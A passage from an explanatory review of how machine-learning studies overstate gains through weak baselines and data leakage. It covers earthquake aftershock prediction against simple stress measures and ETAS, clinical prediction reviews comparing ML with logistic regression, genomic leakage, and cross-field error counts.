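Risk scales are often a simpler baseline than logistic regression. A machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs from health records should outperform a short checklist even if the model's flexibility adds nothing. The review's finding is therefore more discouraging than a tie with logistic regression would be, although the studies' poor quality makes it hard to know how well a carefully built and validated model would do.

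## Earthquake aftershocks: a neural network against a weak baseline

Most of the false gains in the travel, civil war and self-injury studies came from tests that inflated the flexible model's score. A model with a correct score can also seem to be a large advance if the study compares it with a weak baseline, one that performs much worse than other simple models available at the time. A well-known example is a neural network for predicting the locations of earthquake aftershocks.

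Seismologists have reliable formulas for how quickly aftershocks die away after a large earthquake (the mainshock), but predicting where they will occur is harder. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues reported in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (*Nature*, 2018) that their neural network predicted aftershock locations with an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb failure stress change, perhaps the most widely used physical criterion.

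### The cells, the inputs and the network

The team used 199 published reconstructions of how faults slipped in 118 mainshocks. They divided the rock around each fault into 5 km cubes, out to 100 km horizontally and down to 50 km. They labeled a cube positive if at least one aftershock occurred in it between one second and one year after the mainshock. In the training data, 85,850 of 4.74 million cubes (1.8%) were positive.

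The inputs describe how the mainshock changed the stress in each cell. Six numbers describe this change, three for pushing or pulling along the axes and three for shear. The team gave the network the absolute value of each number and the negative of that absolute value, for 12 inputs in all. The network had six hidden layers of 50 units each and 13,451 free parameters.

They used a grouped split by mainshock, training the network on about three quarters of the earthquakes and testing it on the rest.

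The Coulomb criterion estimates whether a mainshock has pushed a nearby fault closer to slipping:

ΔCFS = Δτ + μΔσ

Here Δτ is the change in shear stress along the fault, Δσ is the change in stress across it (positive if the two sides press together less), and μ is the friction coefficient, which the team set at 0.4. A positive total means the fault is closer to slipping. The team assumed the nearby faults were parallel to the mainshock's fault. They also computed four versions of the criterion with different sign conventions and kept the best one for each reconstruction, which favored the criterion.

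### Two parameters instead of 13,451

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced the network's AUC of 0.85 and then matched it with a logistic regression that has one input:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)))

The input x is a single summary of the stress change in a cell, such as the sum of the six absolute values. The maximum change in shear stress and the von Mises criterion, an engineering measure of how strongly stress distorts a material, worked equally well. *Nature* published a version of this analysis in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*.

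The logistic regression ranks the cells in the order of x whenever β₁ is positive, so using the stress measure x alone, with no fitted parameters, gives exactly the same AUC. The two parameters only turn x into a probability.

DeVries and colleagues had themselves published the AUCs of two such measures. The table combines their results with those of Mignan and Broccardo. The last column comes from a check in which DeVries and colleagues left out cells more than 5 km below the deepest slip.

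| Cells ranked by | Fitted parameters | AUC, all cells | AUC, without the deepest cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | 0 | 0.583 | 0.580 |
| Von Mises criterion | 0 | 0.847 | 0.838 |
| Maximum change in shear stress | 0 | 0.847 | 0.838 |
| Neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 | 0.833 |
| Logistic regression, one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Logistic regression, distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 | Not reported |

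The network scores 0.266 higher than the Coulomb criterion. Replacing the Coulomb criterion with the maximum change in shear stress accounts for 0.265 of that gain, and replacing that measure with the network adds the remaining 0.001. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from a better stress measure, which requires no machine learning.

The last model in the table doesn't use stress at all. Its inputs are the shortest distance r from the cell to the fault rupture and the average slip d on the fault, both in metres:

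p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)))

Because e^2.32 is about 10, a cell ten times farther away has about a tenth of the odds of containing an aftershock. The odds also grow roughly with the square root of the slip. For a slip of one metre, the formula gives 96% at 1 km, 71% at 10 km and 20% at 100 km. These probabilities are much too high to use as forecasts, because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks. Adjusting for the real share of cells with aftershocks, 1.8%, lowers the 71% to about 4%.

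### Why distance predicts so well

A slipping fault raises stress in some directions and lowers it in others, so a map of the signed changes shows positive and negative lobes around the fault. Without the signs, the lobes can no longer be told apart. In *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, a 2019 review of 77 studies, Mignan and Broccardo point out that the unsigned changes contain little information beyond the distance from the fault and the overall size of the slip. The network, the simple stress measures and the distance model therefore rank the cells in much the same order. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance, roughly as a power law.

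The choice of cells increases how much this pattern raises the AUC, because most of the cells without aftershocks are far from the fault and so are easy to rank below the cells with aftershocks.

Suppose a fault is 60 km long and the study area extends 100 km from it in every direction. The strip within 20 km of the fault covers about 8% of that area. If the strip contains 80% of the cells with aftershocks, a rule that predicts aftershocks everywhere in the strip and nowhere else correctly classifies 80% of the cells with aftershocks and about 92% of the empty ones. Its AUC is the average of the two, 0.86. If the study area extended to 200 km and the added area had no aftershocks, the same rule would have an AUC of 0.89, although it would be no better at predicting where aftershocks occur.

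The check without the deepest cells shows a similar effect in the real data. It removed 20% of the training cells but only 3% of the aftershocks, so most of the removed cells were empty rock that is easy to classify. The AUCs of the two simple measures fell by 0.009 and the network's fell by 0.015, which left the network slightly behind.

A high AUC here mostly shows that a model can distinguish near cells from far ones, and is weak evidence that it can predict which of the near cells will have aftershocks. When Mignan and Broccardo counted every cell with a predicted probability above 50% as a warning, only 5.4% of the warnings were correct, for the network and the logistic regression alike.

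The Coulomb criterion does badly on this test because it is negative in some places near the fault and close to zero far away. It therefore ranks some nearby cells, where aftershocks are common, below very many distant ones. Its low score may also depend on how the team calculated the stress change. In *Forecasting aftershocks*, Mignan (2019) suggests that the stress change could be positive all around the fault if the calculation assumed that the mainshock released all the regional stress. He expects an AUC of about 0.85 in that case, but calls this speculation.

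### The defence that the aim was physical insight

Replying to the *Nature* comment, Meade (2019), the original article's senior author, denied that the critics had found something new. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*, he wrote that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper".

The article supports him on this. Its abstract states that each of three simple stress measures explains more than 98% of the variation in the network's forecast (a calculation for an idealised fault). A figure in the main text shows the AUCs of two of them next to the network's, and the methods section reports the case in which they beat it. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard scientists probe aftershocks with AI* (2018), a year before the comment, Meade said the network's main benefit was that it pointed to a physical quantity seismologists had seldom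 used, the one behind the von Mises criterion.

A flexible model can be useful even if it doesn't outperform a simple one. If a network with thousands of parameters predicts no better than a one-line formula, the formula probably captures most of the predictive information in the inputs. Here, however, the network's inputs left out the signs of the stress changes, so the result can't rule out such information in the signs. DeVries and colleagues also reported that the network's forecast did not fit the idea of well-defined "stress shadows", areas next to the fault where a mainshock makes aftershocks less likely. That finding may largely follow from the choice of inputs, because a stress shadow depends on the sign of the stress change.

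The network was also probably not needed to find these measures. Mignan and Broccardo point out that the same research group ranked simple stress measures without a neural network in 2017 and found AUCs of about 0.85. DeVries and colleagues cite that study and describe only the sum of the absolute values as new, to their knowledge, for explaining aftershock locations.

The network may still have a slight advantage over the simple stress measures. DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 20 datasets with only one reconstruction per mainshock, and the network had a higher AUC than the two simple measures in 18 of them, though the team called the scores comparable. The datasets overlapped heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than 18 wins in independent tests.

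The dispute over insight is partly about the article's purpose, and figures can't settle it. But the abstract gives AUCs only for the network and the Coulomb criterion, so readers could easily take the difference as the benefit of deep learning. *Nature*'s news service announced the result under the headline "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

### Shah's objection about leakage

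Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, separately wrote in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019) that information had leaked between the training and test sets, and that the network was needlessly complex. As a warning sign, he reported that its AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. *Nature* told him that it saw no need for a correction because the article was mainly about gaining insight into nature, not the design of the algorithm. According to Synced, DeVries and Meade replied that his concerns had no scientific basis.

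Shah's post doesn't explain how the information leaked. Splitting the data by mainshock prevents the most obvious leak, in which reconstructions of the same earthquake appear in both the training and the test data. It may not prevent every leak, because neighbouring mainshocks can share aftershocks. The data include two great earthquakes near the Kuril Islands, in November 2006 and January 2007, whose study areas probably overlap. If the split separated them, some of the same aftershocks could be in both sets.

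The high test score is weak evidence of leakage. The test set held only about 30 mainshocks, a quarter of the 118, and some earthquakes are much easier to predict than others. The network's AUC was 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake but 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. A test set with easier earthquakes could produce a higher score than the training set without any leakage. Shah's observation is also hard to reconcile with Mignan's comment to Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting", because an overfitted model normally does worse on test data than on its training data.

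The maximum change in shear stress has no fitted parameters, so leakage from the training data cannot have inflated its AUC of 0.847. If leakage inflated the network's score, the network's true AUC would probably be below 0.847, which would further weaken the claim of a large gain from deep learning.

### Weak baselines in other earthquake studies

Mignan and Broccardo found that nearly all of the 77 studies they reviewed reported positive results, but only 47% compared the neural network with any baseline. Of those that did, 22% used random data or a Poisson model, in which earthquakes occur independently at a constant rate. Most of the others compared the network with other machine-learning methods, which may not have been tuned as carefully.

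Earthquakes cluster in time and space, so any model that captures some of this clustering should beat a Poisson model. The review describes one network that clearly outperformed a Poisson model at predicting the time between earthquakes but performed very similarly to the Weibull distribution, a slightly more general formula.

Mignan and Broccardo also tested a simple rule on simulated earthquakes that cluster but give no advance signal of a large one. The rule predicted large earthquakes only from the recent rate of smaller ones. Its score, the share of events predicted minus the share of quiet periods with a false alarm, reached 0.67, within the range of published neural networks. One widely cited network had a perfect score for earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, but its test data contained only two of them. Mignan and Broccardo acknowledge that the simulation doesn't prove the networks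 failed, but it shows that a high score alone is not evidence of a new ability to predict earthquakes.

### Neural forecasts against ETAS

The usual strong baseline today is ETAS, short for Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence. In this model every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more. The expected rate of earthquakes at a given time and place is a constant background rate plus a contribution from every earlier earthquake:

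rate = μ + Σ g(t, r, m)

Here μ is the background rate and t, r and m are the time since an earlier earthquake, the distance from it and its magnitude. One common version is

g = k · e^(a(m − M)) · e^(−t/τ) / [(t + c)^(1+ω) · (r² + d · e^(γ(m − M)))^(1+ρ)]

M is the smallest magnitude in the data. An earthquake's contribution grows exponentially with its magnitude and fades with time and distance. Larger earthquakes also affect a wider area. The model has nine parameters, including μ. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland use ETAS for their forecasts.

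*How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) calls models of this type the strongest established benchmark and recommends measuring progress by the reduction in log loss compared with ETAS. The improvement over random occurrence can be split in the same way as the AUC gap above:

gain over random = gain of ETAS over random + gain of the new model over ETAS

A new model can therefore show a large gain over random occurrence without adding anything to ETAS.

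In *EarthquakeNPP*, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) tested five neural point processes, which replace the fixed formulas of ETAS with neural networks. Earlier studies had reported that all five did well on earthquake data, but had not compared them with ETAS. A widely used dataset from Japan left out the period around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011. It also alternated training and test periods, so a model could train on aftershocks that happened after the earthquakes it was tested on.

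On California data split by date, none of the five outperformed ETAS overall. Two could simulate future earthquakes fast enough for the tests that seismologists use. For each day, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations of the next 24 hours and checked whether the actual earthquakes fell within the plausible range. A perfectly calibrated model would pass on about 95% of days. The table shows the pass rates for the number of earthquakes and, after the slash, for their locations.

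| Data | ETAS | SMASH (neural) | DSTPP (neural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of California | 95.8% / 92.0% | 86.2% / 68.6% | 86.7% / 88.6% |
| Southern California | 92.6% / 88.3% | 69.6% / 51.1% | 27.4% / 6.1% |
| San Jacinto fault, first catalogue | 95.4% / 91.7% | 81.7% / 55.6% | 85.7% / 85.7% |
| Salton Sea | 93.6% / 90.9% | 75.8% / 53.6% | 87.7% / 88.8% |
| San Jacinto fault, second catalogue | 88.3% / 86.6% | 69.3% / 84.5% | 0.5% / 30.9% |

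Stockman and colleagues scored the other three neural models by the probability they assigned to the actual earthquakes. ETAS was always better at predicting locations. For timing, the neural models were often close to ETAS and sometimes marginally better. They did best in quiet periods, when the background rate drifts but ETAS treats it as constant, and worst after large earthquakes, when forecasts matter most.

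This comparison puts the five neural models at a disadvantage, because ETAS uses the magnitudes of past earthquakes and they don't. Some of them also use as few as 20 past earthquakes, while ETAS uses all of them. The results are good evidence against using these models for public forecasts, but they don't show that a flexible model with the same information would do worse than ETAS. Two neural models from 2023 that predicted only the timing of earthquakes, one of them by the same team, moderately outperformed a version of ETAS without locations.

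More recent studies have found small gains over simple models, or none. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, re-examined his own neural network for weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia. Unlike the linear baseline, the network could adjust to each grid cell's usual activity. Once Alim gave the baseline a separate constant for each cell, the network's advantage shrank to 3.4% and was no longer statistically significant. The remaining advantage came entirely from one cell in one week, out of 4,420 such combinations. Without that case, the network was 0.7% worse than the baseline.

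Alim also found that ETAS, in its usual form, underestimated how often three or more earthquakes occurred in one cell in a week. It predicted 0.72 such cases, but there were six. Adding one parameter for extra variability raised the prediction to 4.45, which is statistically compatible with six, so correcting this weakness didn't require a neural network.

In *PISAS v1.0*, a preprint from September 2026, D'Alessandro used a neural network to predict how many aftershocks would follow a large earthquake within 30 days. On earthquakes from 2020 to 2025, its error was 5.0% lower than that of a linear model based only on magnitude. The network also used depth and recent local activity, so some or all of the improvement may come from these extra inputs.

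Some researchers now combine the two approaches. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) gives a neural model inputs calculated by ETAS and compares the combination with each model alone. Neural models can also be useful without being more accurate. GlobalSpec's *AI tool forecasts earthquake aftershock risk in just seconds* describes one that performed much like ETAS but produced its forecasts in seconds instead of several hours.

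## Clinical prediction: what reviews of published comparisons found

Researchers usually re-examine a study because it is famous or because its results look too good, so the failures described so far can't show how often reported gains are inflated. A systematic review can give a better estimate because it includes every study that meets fixed criteria, whether or not anyone suspects an error. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, compared machine learning with logistic regression across medical studies that had tried both. They found no average difference in AUC in comparisons at low risk of bias, but machine learning had a much higher AUC in the rest.

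### How the review chose and scored its studies

The team searched Medline, a database of medical research, for articles published between January 2016 and August 2017. An article qualified if it built models to diagnose a condition or predict an outcome for individual patients, used at least two inputs, and compared logistic regression with machine learning. The team excluded articles whose authors introduced a new modelling method and so may have a stake in the result. It also excluded models of images, signals and other very high-dimensional data. Of 927 articles, 71 qualified.

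The review counted penalised logistic regression as logistic regression. For machine learning, 30 studies used single decision trees, 28 random forests, 26 neural networks and 24 support vector machines. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs. The median model had 8 events (patients in the rarer outcome group) per input.

Many papers covered several machine-learning models or outcomes, so the 58 papers with usable AUCs supplied 282 comparisons. The team checked each comparison for five signs of bias.

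| Sign of bias | Comparisons where it was present or unclear (of 282) |
|---|---|
| Unclear or biased validation | 119 (42%) |
| Continuous inputs, such as age, cut into categories for only one of the two models | 44 (16%) |
| Data-driven selection of inputs before fitting only one of the models | 39 (14%) |
| Different inputs available to the two models | 14 (5%) |
| Correction for a rare outcome in only one of the models | 5 (2%) |

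A comparison counted as having a low risk of bias only if the answer was a clear "no" on all five points. By that rule, 145 comparisons had a low risk and 137 had a high risk.

The first sign concerns inflated scores, while the other four concern unequal treatment. If a logistic regression is given only whether a patient is over 65 and a random forest is given the exact age, the forest may predict outcomes for new patients better, but partly because it has more information. The high-risk group therefore includes both false gains and real gains over a disadvantaged baseline. Some of the unequal treatment may also have favoured logistic regression.

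### The difference in AUC

An AUC can't exceed 1, so an improvement of 0.05 is much harder to achieve from 0.90 than from 0.70. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore compared the models on the logit scale:

logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

A logistic regression with an AUC of 0.75 has a logit AUC of ln 3, or 1.10. In high-risk comparisons, machine learning scored 0.34 higher on this scale, or 1.44, which converts back to an AUC of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.44)) = 0.81. The last column of the table applies the same conversion to the other results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

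| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning minus logistic regression, logit(AUC) | Machine learning's AUC if logistic regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |

From a baseline of 0.90, the same 0.34 would raise the AUC to only 0.93.

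The low-risk result makes an average gain of 0.06 unlikely, but it is compatible with a gain of up to 0.03 or a slightly larger loss, so it doesn't rule out an advantage as small as the 0.01 that Shortreed and colleagues found in suicide prediction. An average of zero also doesn't mean the two methods tied in every study.

Logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees performed almost identically in *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, which offers an explanation for why flexible models gain so little in medicine. The risk of high blood pressure rises with age and body mass index in roughly the way that logistic regression assumes, so a flexible model can add little except noise. Christodoulou and colleagues also point out that machine learning does best when the inputs largely determine the outcome, as in handwriting recognition.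 Whether a patient recovers usually depends on much that isn't in the record.

### Whether the faults caused the larger gaps

The review shows that studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gaps, but it can't show that the faults caused the gaps, because the studies at high risk may differ in other ways. For example, they may cover different diseases, have fewer patients, or come from researchers who built poor regression models as well as poor tests. Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge they did not investigate what drives the difference, and recommend comparing different scenarios on the same datasets.

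A study could also be rated "high risk" because its reporting was unclear, without anyone having found an error. The most common validation problem, in 27 of the 71 studies, was that the article did not make clear which data the researchers had used for tuning. Clear faults were rarer. Ten studies did not validate at least one of their models, five optimised a model on the test data, and three reported only their best machine-learning results. Some of the 27 unclear studies may have done everything correctly. If so, and if they are otherwise similar to the rest, the average of 0.34 understates the effect of the real faults.

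The reruns of the travel and civil war studies partly fill this gap. On the same data, machine-learning models had a large advantage under faulty validation and little or none under sound validation, so differences between studies can't explain the drop.

In the review, "bias" means a flaw in the comparison, such as tuning on the test data, which would tend to raise the flexible model's score. The case for machine learning in *COVID-19 Prognostic Models* (Al-Hindawi, Abdulaal and colleagues, 2021), a debate about machine learning and traditional statistics, instead treats its better performance at high risk of bias as a potential strength. That interpretation would make sense if "bias" meant a flaw in the patient data that a flexible model could overcome.

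### Small samples, few inputs and older algorithms

A more serious objection is that the review covers the kind of data on which machine learning is least likely to succeed. A flexible model can't learn complicated patterns from a few hundred patients and 19 inputs. Supporters of machine learning often say its advantage is in handling very many inputs.

Christodoulou and colleagues reply that seven of their studies had more than 100 inputs. The median difference in AUC across the 23 comparisons in those studies was −0.005, slightly in favour of logistic regression. All 23 were at high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence, although flawed comparisons elsewhere in the review tended to favour machine learning. They also cite a simulation study suggesting that machine learning needs more data than logistic regression. That is a good reason for caution in small studies, but it also means that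 the two methods might not perform equally well in large ones.

Al-Hindawi and colleagues give the example of a study that used the records of 703,782 adults and 3,599 clinical features to predict acute kidney injury. Random forests and boosted trees had higher AUCs than logistic regression, and recurrent neural networks, which process a patient's record as a sequence, did better still. An advantage for the networks is plausible because a logistic regression can use the order of events only if an analyst turns it into inputs. But a large dataset alone doesn't guarantee a substantial gain over logistic regression. In the even larger suicide study by Shortreed and colleagues, the combined model's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of a logistic regression with the same inputs.

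The algorithms in the review were also fairly simple. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer, and only 16 of the 71 studies used boosted trees. Single decision trees did worse than the other machine-learning methods, so an average that includes them understates what the other methods could achieve. Seven of the 28 studies with random forests used the default settings, and only seven clearly described how they tuned them.

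The logistic regressions were built no more carefully. Only seven studies checked whether an input had a nonlinear effect, and 63 did not mention interactions between inputs. More careful work could have improved either method, so the tie shows how the two compared as medical researchers used them in 2016 and 2017, not how they would compare at their best. It also applies only to the ranking of patients, because 56 of the 71 studies did not examine whether the predicted risks matched the observed ones.

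### How common the faults are

Later reviews found that doubtful methods were still the norm. In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) drew a random sample of the medical literature from 2018 and 2019 and found 152 studies that had developed a machine-learning model. They rated these studies with PROBAST, a standard set of questions about the participants, inputs, outcome and analysis of a prediction study. An analysis with a high risk of bias in any one of these areas is rated high-risk overall.

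They rated 148 of 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias. The total is larger than 152 because 19 studies also tested their model on separate data. Among the 152 models:

- 85 (56%) had too few events for the number of inputs, usually fewer than ten per input
- 62 (41%) handled missing data badly, and another 70 gave no information about it
- 59 (39%) did not properly account for overfitting
- 4 (3%) used inputs that would not be available at the time of prediction, and another 31 gave too little information to tell

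*Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in cancer research. Dhiman and colleagues examined 62 articles from the first eight months of 2019, which contained 152 models, and rated 84% of the models at high risk of bias and 5% at low risk. They also rated the tests that the original researchers had run on separate data, and judged 51% of those to be at high risk. The two reviews share several authors and cover overlapping periods, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

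These ratings concern a model's own score, not its lead over a baseline. They also do not show that machine-learning studies are worse than other prediction studies, because Andaur Navarro and colleagues excluded studies that used only regression. They note that other researchers had already raised concerns about the quality of those studies.

### Genomic studies and the selection of inputs

*Genomic Machine Learning Meta-regression* (Barnett, Onete and colleagues, 2022) measured how much higher the scores were in genetic studies with leakage. It covered 41 studies with 77 models that predicted from people's genetic variants whether they had a disease such as schizophrenia. The average AUC was 0.77. In 44% of the studies, the researchers had used the test data when choosing which variants to include, typically by searching the whole dataset for variants that differed between patients and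 healthy people before splitting it.

An invented example shows how much this can inflate a result. Suppose a dataset has 500 patients, 500 healthy people and 500,000 independent variants, none related to the disease. A filter that keeps variants with a p-value below 0.0001 will let through about 50 by chance. Each of the 50 is more common in one group than in the other in this sample, and the same difference tends to appear among the people later set aside for testing. A score that adds up the 50 variants, each counted in the direction of its difference, would have an AUC of about 0.90 on the test data and 0.50 on anyone else.

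In the data Barnett and colleagues collected, models with this kind of leakage had AUCs 0.16 higher on average, after adjustment for disease type, the amount of training data and the number of settings tuned. As with the review of clinical models, this is a correlation across studies.

This result also concerns models' scores rather than the gaps between machine-learning models and simple baselines, and in the invented example a logistic regression could benefit from the leak about as much as a neural network could. In a simple comparison, non-linear models had AUCs 0.12 higher than linear ones, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. When the analysis adjusted for leakage and the other factors, model type had no significant association with AUC.

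Studies that tuned more settings also reported higher AUCs, by 0.02 per additional setting in a simple regression. Part of this difference may be genuine, since tuning is meant to improve a model, but the relationship with sample size looks suspicious. AUCs rose with the amount of training data among studies that tuned no settings, as one would expect, but fell among those that tuned six or seven. Barnett and colleagues suspect hidden leakage, because trying many settings against the test data helps most when the test set is small. When they measured this fault directly, they found it in 56% of the studies, but it had no significant association with the AUC overall.

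Even people looking for leakage can introduce it. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* re-examined a published model that used gene activity in the mother's blood, and concluded that gene selection had probably leaked information about the test data. The paper also reports that an earlier version of its own study made the same mistake, which a reviewer caught.

### Newer meta-analyses

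More recent reviews of single diseases reach different conclusions about whether machine learning predicts better than simple baselines. Some rate the studies' risk of bias, but none repeats the most informative step of the 2019 review, which was to compare how much machine learning outperformed logistic regression in studies at low and high risk of bias.

One of the largest advantages for machine learning is in predicting obstructive coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. In *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026) pooled 12 studies with 89,143 patients and found that machine learning had an AUC 0.09 higher than traditional approaches (95% interval 0.05 to 0.13). They describe the results as broadly consistent when the studies at high risk of bias are excluded.

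But in 11 of the 12 studies the traditional approach was an existing risk score or model, such as the Framingham Risk Score, and in the other it was the judgement of expert readers. Researchers had developed those scores earlier on other patients, while the new models could adapt to the patients being studied. A logistic regression fitted to the same data would have had the same advantage, and two of the 12 "machine-learning" models were themselves logistic regressions. The result is good evidence that hospitals could improve on the old scores, but little evidence that they need a flexible model to do so.

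When a study reported several models on the same data, Guo and colleagues also used the one with the highest AUC. This favours whichever side of the comparison has more models. If five models are equally good and their test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will on average be 0.023 above their true level. The scores of real models on the same patients tend to rise and fall together, so the effect is usually smaller.

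The results for lung cancer are harder for sceptics of machine learning to dismiss, because the baseline was logistic regression. Didier, Nigro and colleagues (2024), in *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication*, scored 12 studies on the same five signs of bias as the 2019 review and rated nine at low risk. In those nine, the published AUCs for machine learning were higher by a median of 0.035, though logistic regression had the higher AUC in three.

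The two largest leads among the nine, 0.23 and 0.17, come from studies in which logistic regression scored only 0.54 and 0.51, hardly better than chance. In the other seven it scored between 0.56 and 0.77. The two baselines may therefore have been faulty in some way that the five signs don't cover. Without those two studies, the median lead is still positive, at 0.009, so the low-risk studies provide a little support for machine learning.

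The pooled result also differs between the abstract and the results section. The abstract gives AUCs of 0.78 for machine learning and 0.70 for logistic regression and describes machine learning as superior. The results section gives 0.70 and 0.62 and states that the difference was not statistically significant.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* covers leaks from the join that surgeons make in stomach cancer surgery. Its results also weakly favour machine learning. On separate data, machine-learning models had a pooled AUC of 0.85, based on only two studies, and regression models had 0.78, based on four. The difference was not significant. Because the two figures came from different studies, differences between the patients may explain the gap as well as differences between the models do.

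Other reviews found no advantage for machine learning. In *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy*, 13 machine-learning models had a pooled AUC of 0.75, and 18 other models, mostly logistic regressions, had 0.76. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will remain disabled even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Four regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83, and 18 machine-learning models had 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The review could not compare studies by risk of bias because every study had a high risk of bias in its analysis.

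In one of the stroke studies, by Nishi and colleagues, whether a random forest beat logistic regression depended on the version of logistic regression. On test data, the forest had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.90 for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

*The predictive value of machine learning for the response to anti-TNF-α therapy*, a review of drug treatment for Crohn's disease, tested whether AUCs varied with the type of model and with the risk of bias. On training data, other models had AUCs 0.05 higher than logistic regression, but neither factor had a significant effect. The reviewers tested whether biased studies report higher AUCs in general, but they did not test the two factors in combination, which would have been necessary to find out whether bias widens the lead of flexible models.

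Leakage in individual studies can also affect the meta-analyses that pool them. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, re-examined a meta-analysis which had found that models predicting whether a depression treatment will work did better with brain scans than with clinical data. They found signs of leakage in 45% of the brain-scan studies and 38% of the clinical ones, usually because researchers had used the whole dataset to select inputs.

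The meta-analysis measured performance by the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio, which is higher when a model separates the two groups better. Excluding the suspect studies and three that mixed both kinds of data lowered this measure from 2.53 to 2.02 for brain scans and from 1.62 to 1.32 for clinical data. The brain scans' lead shrank by about a quarter, from 0.91 to 0.70, and was only just significant. This compares kinds of data rather than kinds of model, but it is a useful example of leakage that inflated both results, with much of the gap remaining after the exclusions.

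### Age, sex and education against blood proteins

Some medical studies report a high AUC for a new kind of data without comparing it to a simple baseline. In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines*, Ellis and Patel examined this problem using the UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers. For each of 607 diseases, they compared predictions from age, sex and education with predictions from those three facts plus blood protein measurements.

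For most of the diseases, the proteins changed the mean AUC by between 0% and 10%. Ellis and Patel consider the three simple facts competitive, given how much the scores varied between folds. That seems fair at the lower end of the range, but a 10% improvement would raise an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, which many doctors would welcome. For heart disease and stroke, the additional biological data improved the AUC by less than 5% over traditional risk calculators.

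Ellis and Patel also introduced leakage deliberately, for example by normalising the data before splitting it into folds. This raised the mean AUC by 5% to 30%, so leakage could add more than the proteins did. Their short conference abstract doesn't break the results down by disease. The results also concern the value of the inputs, and a flexible model might still beat a logistic regression when both have the proteins.

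### The count across fields

These errors also occur in many fields outside medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan at Princeton University keep a running list of 648 affected studies, drawn from 41 papers that each document errors in a particular field. The share of faulty studies varies widely. The table lists some of the larger reviews.

| Field | Studies reviewed | Studies with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 (91%) |
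| Radiology | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| Computer security | 30 | 22 (73%) |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 (53%) |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 (19%) |
| Neuroimaging | 122 | 18 (15%) |

Only 20 of the 41 papers report how many studies they reviewed. Together, those 20 found errors in 560 of 1,014 studies, or 55%. This rate can't be generalized to all machine-learning studies, because researchers are more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem, and the reviews define errors differently. The law review supplies almost a quarter of the 648 studies. Most of the other 21 papers describe only a few faulty studies each and don't indicate how many sound ones exist.

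The total is probably far below the true number of affected studies, because nobody has checked most of the literature. Reviewers also usually check only the published article, and some errors, like those in the civil war studies, are visible only in the code or data.

The count may be too high in one respect, though. It includes 48 of the 71 studies in the review by Christodoulou and colleagues, on the grounds that they selected inputs on training and test data together. But 48 is the review's total for biased or unclear validation of any kind, and many of those studies were counted only because the article did not explain how the researchers had tuned their models.

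## Tabular benchmarks: tuning the new model and not the baseline

Researchers often spend weeks improving a new model and then run the baseline once, with the software's default settings. This can widen the reported gap because the baseline predicts worse than it could, and the new model's score, which the researchers picked as the best of many, is partly luck.

### What a default baseline leaves out

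Logistic regression has few settings, but careless use can still make it much less accurate. Unscaled inputs probably explain why the logit model did so badly in the published Mobidrive comparison. A penalty on large weights matters most when there are many inputs relative to the number of rows. A regression with 100 weights fitted to 1,000 rows has a log loss on new cases about 0.05 higher than the best possible weights would give, by the approximation k/(2n) used earlier for the bootstrap. That is more than the real lead of 0.042 that boosted trees had in the London travel data.

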